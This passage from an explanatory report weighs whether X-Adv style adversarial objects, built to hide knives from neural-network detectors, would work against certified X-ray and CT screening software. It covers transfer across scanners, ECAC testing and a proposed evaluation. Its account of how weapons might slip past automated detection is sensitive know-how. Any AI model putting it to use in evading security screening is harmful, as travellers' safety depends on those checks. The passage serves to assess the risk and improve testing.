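How far m would rise at a real checkpoint is unknown. X-Adv's physical tests did not include a manufacturer's detection software. X-Adv attacked flat, single-view images like those from ordinary X-ray equipment, and the EU requires a screener to view every image from such equipment. The attack would be a greater threat where software can clear a bag without a screener, but both programs on ECAC's list, which make this possible, work with CT scanners. In a CT scanner's three-dimensional reconstruction, an object beside a knife appears in its own place instead of overlapping the knife. That may make X-Adv's method less effective, though a neural network can still be sensitive to what lies near an item.

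Detectors can differ widely in their ordinary accuracy on another scanner. A group at Durham University reported in 2019 that its detector reached an mAP of 87 across scanners, which suggests that a detector can learn features that do not depend on the machine. But detectors in the comparison by Cani and colleagues scored low on scans from an unfamiliar machine, which is evidence against this. The two studies used different items, scanners and models, so the gap between their scores does not measure progress or decline. It does make ECAC's practice of limiting each result to a named configuration seem sensible.

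These figures are for clean scans and do not directly predict whether an attack transfers. A different scanner may hinder the attacker by making the objects look different from the simulation, but the operator's detector may also be weaker on the new machine even without an attack. X-Adv's objects still worked after a change of scanner, but most traffic-sign attacks failed against commercial cars. A CT scanner with proprietary software differs from the research models at least as much as those cars did.

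Better public evidence would have to come from the authorities or from manufacturers, because outside researchers rarely have access to the software. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (March 2026) summarised an independent assessment of APIDS. It found that automated weapons detection was getting closer but was held back by a shortage of training data, and it called for clarity on performance and testing standards. A test for adversarial objects could use the laboratories that already measure detection for ECAC. It would need to count the bags that raise no alarm, because no screener sees those bags at an alarm-only checkpoint.
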